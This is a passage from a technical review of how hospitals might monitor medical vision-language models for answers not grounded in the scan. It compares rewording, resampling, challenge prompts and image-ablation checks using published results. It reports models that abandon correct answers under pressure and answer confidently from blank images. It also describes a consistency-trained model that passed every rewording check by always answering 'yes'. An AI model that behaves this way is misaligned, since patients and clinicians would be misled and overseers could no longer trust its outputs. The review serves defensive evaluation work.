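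## Monitors that reword, repeat or challenge the question

Calculating the margin requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial suppliers withhold. A monitor that sees only the model's answers can instead reword the question, repeat it with random sampling switched on, or challenge the answer, and flag any answer that changes. All three checks leave the patient's scan in the prompt, so they measure how stable the answer is, not whether the model used the scan to reach it.

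### Rewording the question

A rewording monitor runs the model on a scan with the original question, then with each of K rewordings that keep its meaning. It flags the answer if any rewording produces a different one. This requires K extra runs, plus the work of writing the rewordings.

It is hard to reword a question without changing its answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compiles 26,850 questions about chest radiographs from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible radiograph. It rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. Without such a filter, a monitor would flag correct answers that differed because the rewording had changed the question's meaning. A hospital with a fixed list of questions could write and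 check its rewordings once, in advance.

Researchers count flips per question or per pair of original and reworded question. If one of a question's four rewordings changes the answer, the flip rate is 100% when counted per question and 25% when counted per pair.

The per-question rate rises with the number of rewordings, because each one is another chance for the answer to flip. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, it was 12.4% for questions with three rewordings, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five, while the per-pair rate stayed at about 4.8%. If flips occurred independently at that rate, the per-question rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The observed rates are somewhat lower, which suggests that flips cluster on the same questions.

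The per-pair and per-question flip rates in PSF-Med are easy to confuse because the headline range, from 3% to 37% across models, is per pair, while the methods section defines flips per question. MedGemma-27B has a per-pair rate of 10.6% on MIMIC-CXR and a per-question rate of 8.1%. The per-question rate can't be lower than the per-pair rate when every question has the same number of rewordings, so these figures probably come from different sets of questions.

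How often answers change also depends on the type of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to a form such as "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%. A hospital could therefore make the same monitor look strict or lenient by choosing different rewordings.

### Consistent answers about a blank image

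Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested whether models that flip less use the image less. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the original image with a blank one or another patient's radiograph and checked whether each model's answer stayed the same. They call agreement with the blank-image answer "text-only agreement", although the model does receive an image. The last column comes from a separate breakdown, whose other figures differ from those in the table by up to 2.4 points.

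| Model | Flip rate, real image | Same answer with blank image | Changed by another patient's image | Flip rate, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 15.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma-4B, but its answers matched its blank-image answers more often and it responded less to swapped radiographs. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that models can achieve low flip rates by relying on the question text. CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, because it flipped most often and still matched its blank-image answers more than MedGemma-4B did. The negative correlation between flip rate and the "Dangerous" share in their image-removal study also supports their conclusion, but it is partly arithmetic. MedGemma-27B was also the most accurate of the three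 on questions with verified labels, and an accurate model's answers will often match a good guess from the text.

The last column is the most useful for judging a monitor. No answer about a blank image can be grounded, so a good monitor would flag nearly all such answers. A rewording monitor would flag only 15.2% of MedGemma-27B's answers about blank images, compared with 9.4% of its answers about real radiographs.

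A monitor that either flags an answer or doesn't has an AUROC of (1 + share of failures flagged − share of non-failures flagged) / 2. If the blank-image answers count as failures and the real-image answers as non-failures, the AUROC is 0.51 for CheXagent and 0.53 for MedGemma-27B, both close to chance, and 0.63 for MedGemma-4B. Some of the real-image answers were presumably ungrounded too, which would make these figures too low.

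Rewording the question finds unstable answers, but Sadanandan and Behzadan could predict many of them from the entropy of a single run. The extra runs are therefore hard to justify where a hospital can read the model's probabilities.

### Training a model to pass the check

A developer can train a model to give the same answer however a clinician words the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, did this with MedGemma-4B by minimising

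½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)]

Here p and p′ are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the original and reworded question, and y is the correct answer. The KL terms are the consistency penalty from the image-removal study, and a model can reduce them without using the scan. The remaining terms, weighted by λ, penalise wrong answers.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a model on the KL terms alone, it learned to answer "yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell to chance, but it would have passed every rewording check.

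With λ set to 1, the flip rate on 158 MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 250 balanced PadChest questions, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The accuracy terms prevented the collapse, but they don't guarantee that the model uses the scan, and the main results include no test with the image removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan's other study did include that test. It found that MedGemma had become more consistent and more likely to repeat its text-only answer, while LLaVA-Rad had changed in the opposite direction on PadChest.

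A model can be made more consistent without relying less on the image. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into many features, and found a feature in layer 17 of MedGemma-4B that often changed when an answer flipped. Setting this feature to zero lowered the per-question flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The share of answers that matched the blank-image answer fell slightly, from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed after an image swap rose from 30.8% to 32.4%.

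It is less clear what the feature represents. PSF-Med reports that it responds to formal wording and stays at 50 or below for "Does this show X?". The consistency-training paper, by the same authors, reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature distinguishes asking whether a finding is present from asking to rule it out.

### Asking the same question many times

Language models can choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A repetition monitor uses this variation. The best-known version for free text is discrete semantic entropy (DSE), which works as follows:

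1. Ask the model the same question about the same scan n times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "simple cyst" and "benign cyst" count as one answer.
3. Divide the size of each group by n to get its share, P.
4. Compute DSE = −Σ P log₁₀ P over the groups.
5. Reject the question if DSE is above a threshold.

Suppose a model describes a liver lesion ten times. Six answers mean a cyst, three a haemangioma and one a metastasis. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so DSE is 0.133 + 0.157 + 0.100 = 0.39. The table compares this with other ways in which ten answers could split:

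| Group sizes | DSE | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 9, 1 | 0.14 | Accept | Accept |
| 6, 4 | 0.29 | Accept | Accept |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.39 | Reject | Accept |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.65 | Reject | Reject |

With only two possible answers, DSE can't exceed log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore never reject a yes-or-no answer. Even a threshold of 0.3 would accept an answer that the model contradicted in four samples out of ten, so yes-or-no questions need a much lower threshold.

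An answer drawn from the question text passes this check if the text makes it probable enough. At a margin of 3, for example, p(yes) is 0.95 and the chance that all 15 samples are "yes" is 48%, whether the margin came from the question or the scan. Repetition varies the random choice of words but keeps the question and the scan fixed, so it can't distinguish the two cases. *PROVE* (2026) makes the similar point that consistency checks tend to reinforce errors that come from a systematic misreading.

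When a model answers "yes" or "no" immediately, repeated sampling only estimates the probabilities that a margin monitor reads directly. Even 15 samples give only a rough estimate, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in all 15 samples 21% of the time. Repetition is more useful when the supplier hides the probabilities, or when the answer is a phrase that the model could word in many ways.

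### Discrete semantic entropy in radiology

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested DSE on two older commercial models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. They used 500 questions from the VQA-Med 2019 benchmark, split evenly between imaging modality, plane, organ and abnormality, plus 206 hospital cases in which the model had to name the diagnosis. Each model answered each question 15 times at a temperature of 1, then grouped its own answers by meaning. They measured accuracy on a separate answer generated with almost no randomness.

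| Model | Accuracy, all 706 questions | Accuracy with DSE up to 0.6 | Accuracy with DSE up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 65.9% (29% rejected) | 76.3% (53% rejected) |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 60.4% (11% rejected) | 68.3% (29% rejected) |

(The article prints 62.9% in place of 65.9% and 63.8% in place of 68.3%. Neither printed figure agrees with the article's own gains or with its results for the separate datasets, which give the values above.)

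At the same threshold, GPT-4.1 seems to benefit less than GPT-4o, mainly because its answers vary less and fewer are rejected. With thresholds of 0.6 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for GPT-4.1, both models kept 499 questions and the gains were almost equal, at 14.2 and 13.5 points. Wienholt and colleagues advise choosing the threshold separately for each model.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting the harder types of question. GPT-4o was right on 81.6% of modality questions, such as whether an image was a CT or an MRI, but on only 13.6% of abnormality questions. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter kept 114 of the 125 modality questions and 11 of the 125 abnormality questions. Randomly keeping the same number of questions of each type would still have raised accuracy from 51.7% to about 69.5%. So about 18 of the 24.6 points came from the change in the mix of questions, and about 7 from selecting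 better answers within each type. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding gains were about 9.5 and 4 points. A hospital could get the larger part of the gain without the filter by not asking these models about abnormalities.

Those are the questions a hospital would most want to ask. Of the 31 abnormality answers from GPT-4.1 that passed the 0.3 threshold, only 3 were correct, a slightly lower share than without the filter. The other 28 were wrong even though the samples mostly agreed. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that DSE measures consistency, not correctness, and give an example of a wrong answer with a DSE of zero. They didn't repeat any questions without the image, so their results don't show how many ungrounded answers the filter catches.

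The method is also expensive. Fifteen answers require 210 comparisons, because the model checks every pair in both directions. Wienholt and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 for the comparisons. Running the calls in parallel kept the delay to about 6 seconds, twice that of a single call. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* proposes a method that needs three runs instead of 20 or more samples, and no second model.

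### Challenging the answer

A challenge monitor sends the answer back to the model with an objection and flags the answer if the model changes it. This takes as little as one extra turn. The monitor would detect ungrounded answers if models changed them more readily than answers based on a scan.

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 questions from the Italian State Examination for physicians. Each had five options and an image to interpret, such as an ECG, a CT scan or a photograph of a skin lesion. An unnamed commercial model answered each question once with the real image and once with a white rectangle of the same size. Its instructions allowed it to decline if it couldn't use the image.

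In separate runs, the researchers then applied two kinds of pressure for ten turns. One was a plain request, in Italian, to reconsider: "Are you sure about this answer?" The other was an invented claim that three independent specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a specific incorrect option. The table shows how often the answer changed after the first challenge, on questions that the model had answered with both images:

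| Challenge | Questions | Changed with real image | Changed with blank image | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 56 | 62.5% | 51.8% | −10.7 points (−20.9 to −0.1) |
| Three specialists disagree | 54 | 94.4% | 98.1% | +3.7 points (−2.9 to +12.5) |

If answers given with a blank image count as failures, the AUROC is 0.45 for "Are you sure?" and 0.52 for the specialists. When asked if it was sure, the model abandoned its answers slightly more often with the real image than with the blank one, and a monitor needs the opposite. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.11 in an exact test on the same data).

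After the first claim that specialists favoured a different option, 110 answers changed, all to that option, and most then stayed there. Over ten turns, the model changed its answer an average of 1.9 times under this challenge. When asked "Are you sure?" instead, it changed its answer an average of 7.4 times, and on 18 of 56 questions with a blank image it did so every turn.

The full results show that this wandering depended on the question, although partial data had suggested that it might be a sign of missing evidence. On the four questions that the model had previously answered correctly only with the image, it averaged 9.75 changes with the real image and 10 with the blank one. On the 38 that it had always answered correctly with or without the image, the averages were 6.76 and 6.35.

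Those 38 questions are also the main weakness of the experiment. If the model could answer them from the text, its answers with the real image may have been ungrounded too, so the comparison would show little difference even if challenges worked perfectly. The four questions that required the image are a better test. The model abandoned its correct answer to all four at the first challenge of either kind, so a monitor would have flagged all four grounded answers. With only four cases, however, the true false alarm rate could be as low as 47%.

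Challenging an answer can also turn it from correct to incorrect. Across both challenges and both images, 100 answers to the 38 questions had changed by the tenth turn, 99 of them from correct to incorrect. That proportion mostly reflects how Felizzi and colleagues chose the questions, as they point out, because an answer that starts out correct can only become wrong. The number of changes is more worrying, since there were at most 152 conversations and about two thirds ended with a different answer. A clinician who routinely asked this model to reconsider would lose many correct answers, so a monitor should never pass on the answer given after a challenge.

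The study is small, with one examination, one language and one main model. The main model changed so many answers that there was little room for a difference between real and blank images, so a second model from another supplier provides a useful check. It was tested only with the claim about specialists on the 38 questions, and changed 34.2% of its answers with the real image and 36.8% with the blank one. Felizzi and colleagues hadn't decided in advance how large a difference would make the method useful. For the specialists' claim, their data rule out that blank images increased the share of changed answers by more than 10.5 points, but don't rule out a smaller increase. Between 5% and 8% of answers also differed between two identical runs before any challenge. From the second turn on, the model may have been reacting to the repetition itself, which it mentioned in 87 of the 120 conversations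 about the specialists.

### What the model writes about the image

A monitor can also check the model's output for remarks about the image, without extra runs. Before any challenge, the output described the image as blank or unusable on 35 of the 60 questions paired with a white rectangle. Of those 35 outputs, 6 were refusals and 29 gave confident answers.

Felizzi and colleagues conclude that such remarks fail as a signal because the model answers regardless, which is true for a clinician who reads only the chosen option. Software that searched the full reply could still catch all 35, or 58% of the blank images, but this would be useful only if the model rarely makes the same remark about real scans, a rate the paper doesn't report. The search would also have to allow for varied wording, since a simple pattern that required the words for "image" and "blank" to be adjacent missed five of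 six real examples.

The monitor would have to read the model's remarks before anyone challenges the answer. On one question, where a blank image replaced the ECG, the model first wrote that it could see no tracing. When asked if it was sure, it described an irregular heart rhythm. Two turns later it withdrew the description and wrote that the image seemed to be empty, but still chose another option.

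A blank white image is also the easiest case to catch, since a program can detect it without a language model. When the scan is real but the model doesn't use it, the output may contain no remark to find. Remarks about real scans can also be unreliable. Given the actual ECG, the model correctly described raised ST segments, a sign of a heart attack, in four leads. After the claim about the specialists, it reinterpreted the same tracing as showing depressed ST segments.

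### Grounding and sycophancy across models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, right or wrong. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) measured it in six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical questions. Each model was told that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a clinical guideline contradicted its correct answer. Qwen3-VL, which had the best grounding score, gave up every correct answer under all three kinds of pressure. IDEFICS2 kept 30.3% of its correct answers on VQA-RAD but had a much worse grounding score.

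Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between hallucination and sycophancy scores was −0.53, so models that seemed better grounded tended to be more sycophantic. These 18 points come from only six models, and averaging each model's scores across datasets gave a correlation of −0.49, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the relationship may also be built into the scores. The hallucination score is an entropy calculated from the model's outputs for lightly and heavily blurred images, while the sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's original confidence. A confident model will tend to have low entropy, and if it gives up most of its answers, it will also have a high sycophancy score. Replacing the sycophancy score with the unweighted share of answers each model kept avoids this problem. The published figures then give rank correlations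 with the hallucination score of 0.26 to 0.43 on the three datasets. These correlations are still consistent with a trade-off, but they are weak evidence for one because they come from six models.

Even a strong correlation across models would not show whether challenging a model can reveal which of its answers are ungrounded. Aranya and Desai asked whether better-grounded models resist pressure, while Felizzi and colleagues asked whether one model defends its grounded answers better than its ungrounded ones. For example, one model might give up 90% of its answers when challenged, and a less grounded model 50%. If each gave up grounded and ungrounded answers at the same rate, challenging them would not help a hospital decide which answers to trust.

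## Monitors that compare answers with and without the image

A monitor can run the model again without the patient's scan, or with a different image, and measure how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the scan probably made little difference, and the monitor flags the answer. This check is more direct than rewording, repeating or challenging the question, which all leave the scan in the prompt.

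### The second run

For a yes-or-no question, the monitor works as follows:

1. Run the model on the scan x and the question q, and record the answer and the margin m(x, q).
2. Replace the scan with a reference input r, such as no image, a black square, a noisy copy of the scan or another patient's scan. Keep the rest of the prompt the same.
3. Run the model again and record the new answer and the margin m(r, q).
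4. Compute a score for the difference between the two outputs.
5. Flag the answer if the score is below a threshold chosen in advance.

The simplest score is whether the answer changed. It needs no probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. A finer score is the change in margin, m(x, q) − m(r, q), which equals the image contribution when the second run has no image. The third option is the KL divergence between the two answer distributions:

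KL = Σ p(a | x, q) · log [p(a | x, q) / p(a | r, q)]

The sum runs over the candidate answers a, so this score also works for multiple-choice questions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

These scores can disagree. Suppose the text-only margin is 2 and the margin with the scan is 4. The model answers "yes" both times, so a monitor that looks for a changed answer flags it. But the scan multiplied the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4, so it did add evidence. The table compares this case (A) with three other invented ones:

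| Case | Text-only margin | Margin with scan | p(yes), text only → with scan | Answer changed? | Change in margin | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +4.0 | 0.88 → 0.98 | No | +2.0 | 0.073 |
| B | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.27 → 0.73 | Yes | +2.0 | 0.462 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | −0.4 | 0.020 |
| D | +6.0 | +4.0 | 0.998 → 0.98 | No | −2.0 | 0.020 |

The margin changed by the same amount in A and B, but the divergence is six times larger in B because A involves probabilities near 1, which have little room to change. C and D have the same divergence, although a tiny shift reversed the answer in C and a large shift did not reverse it in D.

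The direction of the change also matters. In case D, the scan moved the margin away from "yes", but the model still answered "yes" because the question favored it so strongly. A monitor that measures only the size of the change treats A and D alike. To distinguish them, a monitor can instead measure how far the scan moved the margin towards the model's answer, which is +2 in A and −2 in D, and flag low or negative values.

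Sadanandan and Behzadan's AUROC of 0.76 came from a score of this general type. They also used the model's answer without the image to decide which cases were "Dangerous", so the result is not independent evidence that the method works.

### Choosing the reference input

The same answer can pass or fail depending on the reference input. Suppose the margin is 4 with the patient's scan, 2 with no image, −3 with noise and 3.5 on average with other patients' scans. The scan then appears to have contributed 2, 7 and 0.5 relative to the three references, respectively. A monitor with a threshold of 1 would accept the answer if the reference were no image or noise, and flag it if the reference were other patients' scans.

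Such large differences are plausible because three of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues audited never answered "yes" when shown noise or a cat. Replacing the original image with either picture would therefore make a "yes" look grounded and a "no" look ungrounded.

Leaving the image out causes a similar problem, because the second output may mostly reflect how the model reacts to strange input. The distance between the two outputs can then be large even if the model would give the same answer for every real scan.

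Another patient's scan is normal input, but a single one may happen to show the same finding. Averaging over K reference scans is more stable:

image contribution = m(x, q) − (1/K) · Σ m(xₖ, q)

The mix of reference scans still matters. Suppose a model that reads scans well has a margin of +5 when a finding is present and −5 when it is absent. If 81% of the reference scans show the finding, the average margin is 3.1. A correct "yes" then differs from the average by only 1.9, while a correct "no" differs by 8.1, so a monitor that flags differences below 3 would flag every correct "yes". If half the scans show the finding, the average is zero and both answers differ from it by 5. A hospital would therefore need labeled reference scans to balance the set. It could store the averages for a fixed list of questions, as with text-only margins.

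Whatever reference the monitor uses, a change in the margin does not prove that the finding caused it, because a pacemaker, a chest tube or a different view might have.

### The Visual Grounding Score

A written answer has no single margin, but a monitor can compare the two runs at every token. Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, do this with a Visual Grounding Score (VGS):

1. Add random noise to the scan once, before the answer begins.
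2. For the next token, run the model on both the original and the noisy scan, with the same question and the same answer so far.
3. For every token t in the vocabulary, compute VGS(t) = [P(t | original) − P(t | noisy)] / [P(t | original) + P(t | noisy)].
4. Multiply P(t | original) by 1 + α · VGS(t), using 0.01 if that factor is lower. The default α is 1.
5. Rescale the results to sum to 1, choose the most probable token and repeat.

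VGS runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a model must identify which lung has an effusion. With the original scan, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to "left" and 0.45 to "right". With the noisy scan, "left" rises to 0.85 and "right" falls to 0.15. The VGS is −0.21 for "left" and +0.50 for "right". Reweighting changes the original probabilities to 0.39 and 0.61, so the model now answers "right".

The method was designed to correct answers as the model writes them. A monitor could instead flag answers whose important words have a low VGS, but it would also have to check the VGS of the alternative words. In case A above, the VGS of "yes" is 0.05, which Kolli and colleagues would interpret as independence from the image. But the VGS of "no" is −0.74, so the scan had nearly eliminated that answer.

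In tests on three medical models and two benchmarks, VQA-RAD and MIMIC-Diff-VQA, the method raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 0.1 to 9.1 percentage points. An older technique that subtracts the noisy-image scores with a fixed weight lowered accuracy in five of the six.

These gains are weak evidence that VGS identifies ungrounded words. The largest were for MedGemma, at 8.2 and 9.1 points, but DoLA raised MedGemma's accuracy by 7.1 and 5.4 points on the same benchmarks. DoLA compares early and late layers of the model and does not alter the image, so much of MedGemma's improvement may be unrelated to grounding.

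The strength of the noise is also unclear. The formula adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 and Poisson noise with a mean of 70 to the pixel values. The Poisson noise would turn the whole scan white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the Gaussian noise would be invisible if they run from 0 to 255. If the noisy scan is still readable, even a grounded word keeps its probability and gets a VGS near zero.

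Kolli and colleagues didn't test VGS as a detector, but *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested another token-by-token image contrast on captions of everyday photographs. On 50 photographs, its AUROC for finding hallucinated words was 0.588, compared with 0.380 for entropy and 0.401 for confidence. An AUROC of 0.380 means the hallucinated words usually had lower entropy than the others. Flagging low-entropy words would have given 0.620, better than the image contrast, although the comparison is unfair because the direction would have been chosen after seeing the results. On 100 photographs, with 115 hallucinated words among 9,397, the contrast scored 0.574. Averaging the contrast over each caption did not separate captions with hallucinations from those without.

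Long answers are also harder to compare, because a model can change its description of the scan without changing its conclusion. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on medical images often described visual details in its VQA-RAD answers. In 69.6% of the responses that did so, the final answer stayed the same after the image changed. A monitor that compares whole responses could therefore find a large difference even when the conclusion is the same, so it should score the conclusion separately.

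### Masking image tokens inside the model

Instead of altering the picture, a monitor can hide part of it inside the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *VIHD*, hide the image tokens that receive the most attention and combine this with repeated sampling. VIHD stands for Visual Intervention-based Hallucination Detection, and it works in five steps:

1. Record how much attention each layer gives to the image tokens while the model writes an answer. Choose the run of consecutive layers, half of the total, that gives them the most.
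2. Sample ten answers in the normal way.
3. Sample ten more, masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in the chosen layers at each step.
4. Group all 20 answers by meaning. Let P be the share of normal answers in each group and P′ the share of masked answers.
5. Combine the shares and compute the entropy. If P and P′ are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95), average them. Otherwise use 2P − P′. Pass the result through a softmax, which turns it into probabilities, and flag the answer if the entropy is high.

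The formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Here are the scores for three invented sets of answers about a liver lesion:

| Ten normal answers | Ten masked answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cyst | 10 cyst | 0 |
| 10 cyst | 2 cyst, 8 abscess | 0.25 |
| 9 cyst, 1 abscess | 9 cyst, 1 abscess | 0.62 |

In the first row, hiding the image tokens made no difference, as one would expect from a confident ungrounded answer. But all 20 answers fall into one group, so the entropy is zero and no threshold above zero can flag the answer. In the second row, the answer clearly depended on the hidden tokens, yet it gets a higher suspicion score. VIHD can detect ungrounded answers that vary, but it misses those the model repeats every time.

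As an error detector, it did well. Chen and colleagues tested it on two medical models, Hulu-4B and Lingshu-7B. The closest competitor was VASE, which Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* and which compares the meanings of answers about the original image and a distorted one. The table gives the AUROCs on all questions:

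| Model | Benchmark | Best token-probability score | VASE | VIHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-4B | VQA-RAD | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| | SLAKE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| | VQA-Med-2019 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Lingshu-7B | VQA-RAD | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| | SLAKE | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | VQA-Med-2019 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

An answer counted as a failure if it scored below 1 on GREEN, an automated grader that counts matched findings and clinical errors. These AUROCs therefore do not directly measure grounding.

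How much the choice of image tokens matters is also uncertain. On VQA-RAD with Hulu-4B, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance, and VIHD raised it by almost 0.3. Masking random image tokens instead of the most attended ones lowered VIHD's AUROC by only 0.07, so about three quarters of the improvement remained.

### BICR: a probe trained with black images

A second run adds time to every answer. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by using the second image only in training. Its method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the answer is correct.

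For each training question, they run the model once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. They save the hidden state, the vector of activations in the final layer, at the last token of the prompt. The probe turns the two hidden states into two confidence values, c(real) and c(black). Training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

- Two penalties apply when c(real) does not match whether the answer was correct. One is the standard cross-entropy loss and the other is the squared error, known as the Brier score.
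- The ranking penalty is max(0, γ − [c(real) − c(black)]). It applies only to questions the model answered correctly with the real image.

If γ is 0.2, a pair of values of 0.90 and 0.85 has a penalty of 0.15, while a pair of 0.90 and 0.60 has none. In daily use, the monitor runs the model once on the patient's scan and passes the hidden state to the probe. It can flag a question before the model starts answering.

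This training objective does not fully match the task of a grounding monitor. The ranking penalty applies to every correct answer, including those the model would have given with the black image. The probe can reduce the penalty by learning to recognize a black image from the hidden state and lowering its confidence there. Recognizing black images is of little use when every image is a real scan and the model ignores some of them.

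The probe did improve error detection. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested it with five open models on 30,514 questions, 15% of them medical. Its average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a probe of the same type trained only to predict correctness. Removing the ranking penalty lowered the AUROC by 0.033. They also tried white, noisy, blurred and pixel-shuffled images in training, but black images worked best on every measure. That result applies to training a probe to predict errors, so it doesn't justify choosing black images for a monitor that runs the model twice.

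They describe the difference between the two hidden states as a proxy for grounding, and consider such a difference necessary but not sufficient. They also report that BICR's confidence was more accurate than other methods' on answers that stayed the same when the image changed. This doesn't mean its confidence was lower on those answers, which a hospital would need in order to flag them.

### Seven estimators, then nine

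*Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, June 2026) tested BICR on medical images, comparing seven ways of estimating confidence on five open models and three medical datasets. All three researchers had also worked on BICR. They trained every probe on everyday photographs and applied it to medical images without changes. No method was reliably best. With errors limited to 20% of accepted answers, a well-calibrated score made it possible to accept answers for about a third of the radiology cases but almost none of the pathology cases.

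The revised version has nine methods and a stricter test. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, split each dataset into two halves by question. On one half, they chose the lowest threshold for which they could be 95% confident that the error rate would stay within 20%. They then measured coverage on the other half. This "certified coverage" is zero if no threshold qualifies. The datasets were SLAKE (radiology), GMAI-MMBench (many types of medical image) and PATH-VQA (pathology). The results below combine all five models:

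| Method | What it uses | AUROC for correctness (SLAKE / GMAI / PATH) | Certified coverage (SLAKE / GMAI / PATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-likelihood | Token probabilities | 0.659 / 0.626 / 0.651 | 11.5% / 7.1% / 0% |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.658 / 0.625 / 0.653 | 11.5% / 7.1% / 0% |
| P(True) | Model's probability that its answer is correct | 0.646 / 0.617 / 0.561 | 9.9% / 0% / 0% |
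| Self-Probing | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.632 / 0.557 / 0.573 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Prompt Ensemble | Average over ten rewordings and the original | 0.634 / 0.608 / 0.641 | 3.6% / 0% / 0% |
| SAPLMA | Probe on one hidden state | 0.628 / 0.580 / 0.575 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| InternalInspector | Probe on several kinds of internal state | 0.681 / 0.603 / 0.614 | 7.6% / 0% / 0% |
| CCPS | Probe on disturbed internal states | 0.543 / 0.523 / 0.556 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
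| BICR | Probe trained with black images | 0.695 / 0.627 / 0.589 | 6.0% / 2.1% / 0% |

BICR had the highest AUROC on two datasets, but the two simplest scores had the highest certified coverage. No other method's AUROC differed significantly from BICR's across the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

The fall from about a third of radiology cases to 11.5% comes mostly from the stricter test. In the revised paper, BICR could still accept 34.6% of SLAKE answers if the threshold was chosen on the same answers used to test it. A hospital can't do this because it has to set the threshold before it sees the cases.

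Combining five models also makes the results look worse than they would for a hospital that uses one good model. When each model had its own threshold, the best method certified 47.8% to 54.6% of SLAKE answers for the three most accurate models, 5% for DeepSeek-VL2 and none for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. But the two halves of SLAKE shared images, so these figures apply to new questions about familiar scans. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the image as the unit in the combined test, none of the nine methods certified any SLAKE answers.

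Retraining the probe on medical questions raised BICR's certified coverage. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, half for retraining and half for setting the threshold, coverage rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA, it rose from zero to 11.4% with 2,500 questions. However, no method achieved a combined certificate at a 10% error limit with this even split, and no method achieved a certificate for any single model at 5%.

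Much of the improvement in ranking didn't require the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether answers were correct using only the question and its category. On SLAKE, it had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR and 0.835 for the retrained BICR. The classifier was learning which kinds of question the models usually got right. But it certified only 13.3% of answers, so the retrained BICR had learned more than that.

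The most relevant experiment for grounding used 5,000 questions from GMAI-MMBench. The researchers replaced each medical image with three unrelated photographs in turn and identified the answers whose text never changed. These answers were less accurate than the others, so a well-calibrated score should have been 1.71 percentage points lower on them. BICR's confidence was instead 0.72 points higher on these answers, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.40 points higher after retraining. SAPLMA and InternalInspector were both about 2 points more confident on the unchanged answers.

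Only P(True) gave significantly lower confidence, by 1.36 points. That result excludes Gemma-3-27B, which had only five unchanged answers. The difference disappears when that model is included, so the result isn't a strong argument for using P(True) instead.

The test is limited because it used photographs instead of other patients' scans, counted slightly reworded answers as changed, and included no medical models such as MedGemma. Still, the finding that BICR didn't lower its confidence is more credible because the study's three authors had all helped develop BICR. The finding also fits the problem with the ranking penalty, which trains the probe to lower its confidence when the image is black but doesn't identify the real images that the model ignored.

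### Runs, delay and access

The methods differ greatly in what they cost and what they need from the supplier:

| Monitor | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | Answers only | One run |
| Change in margin or divergence | Token probabilities | One run |
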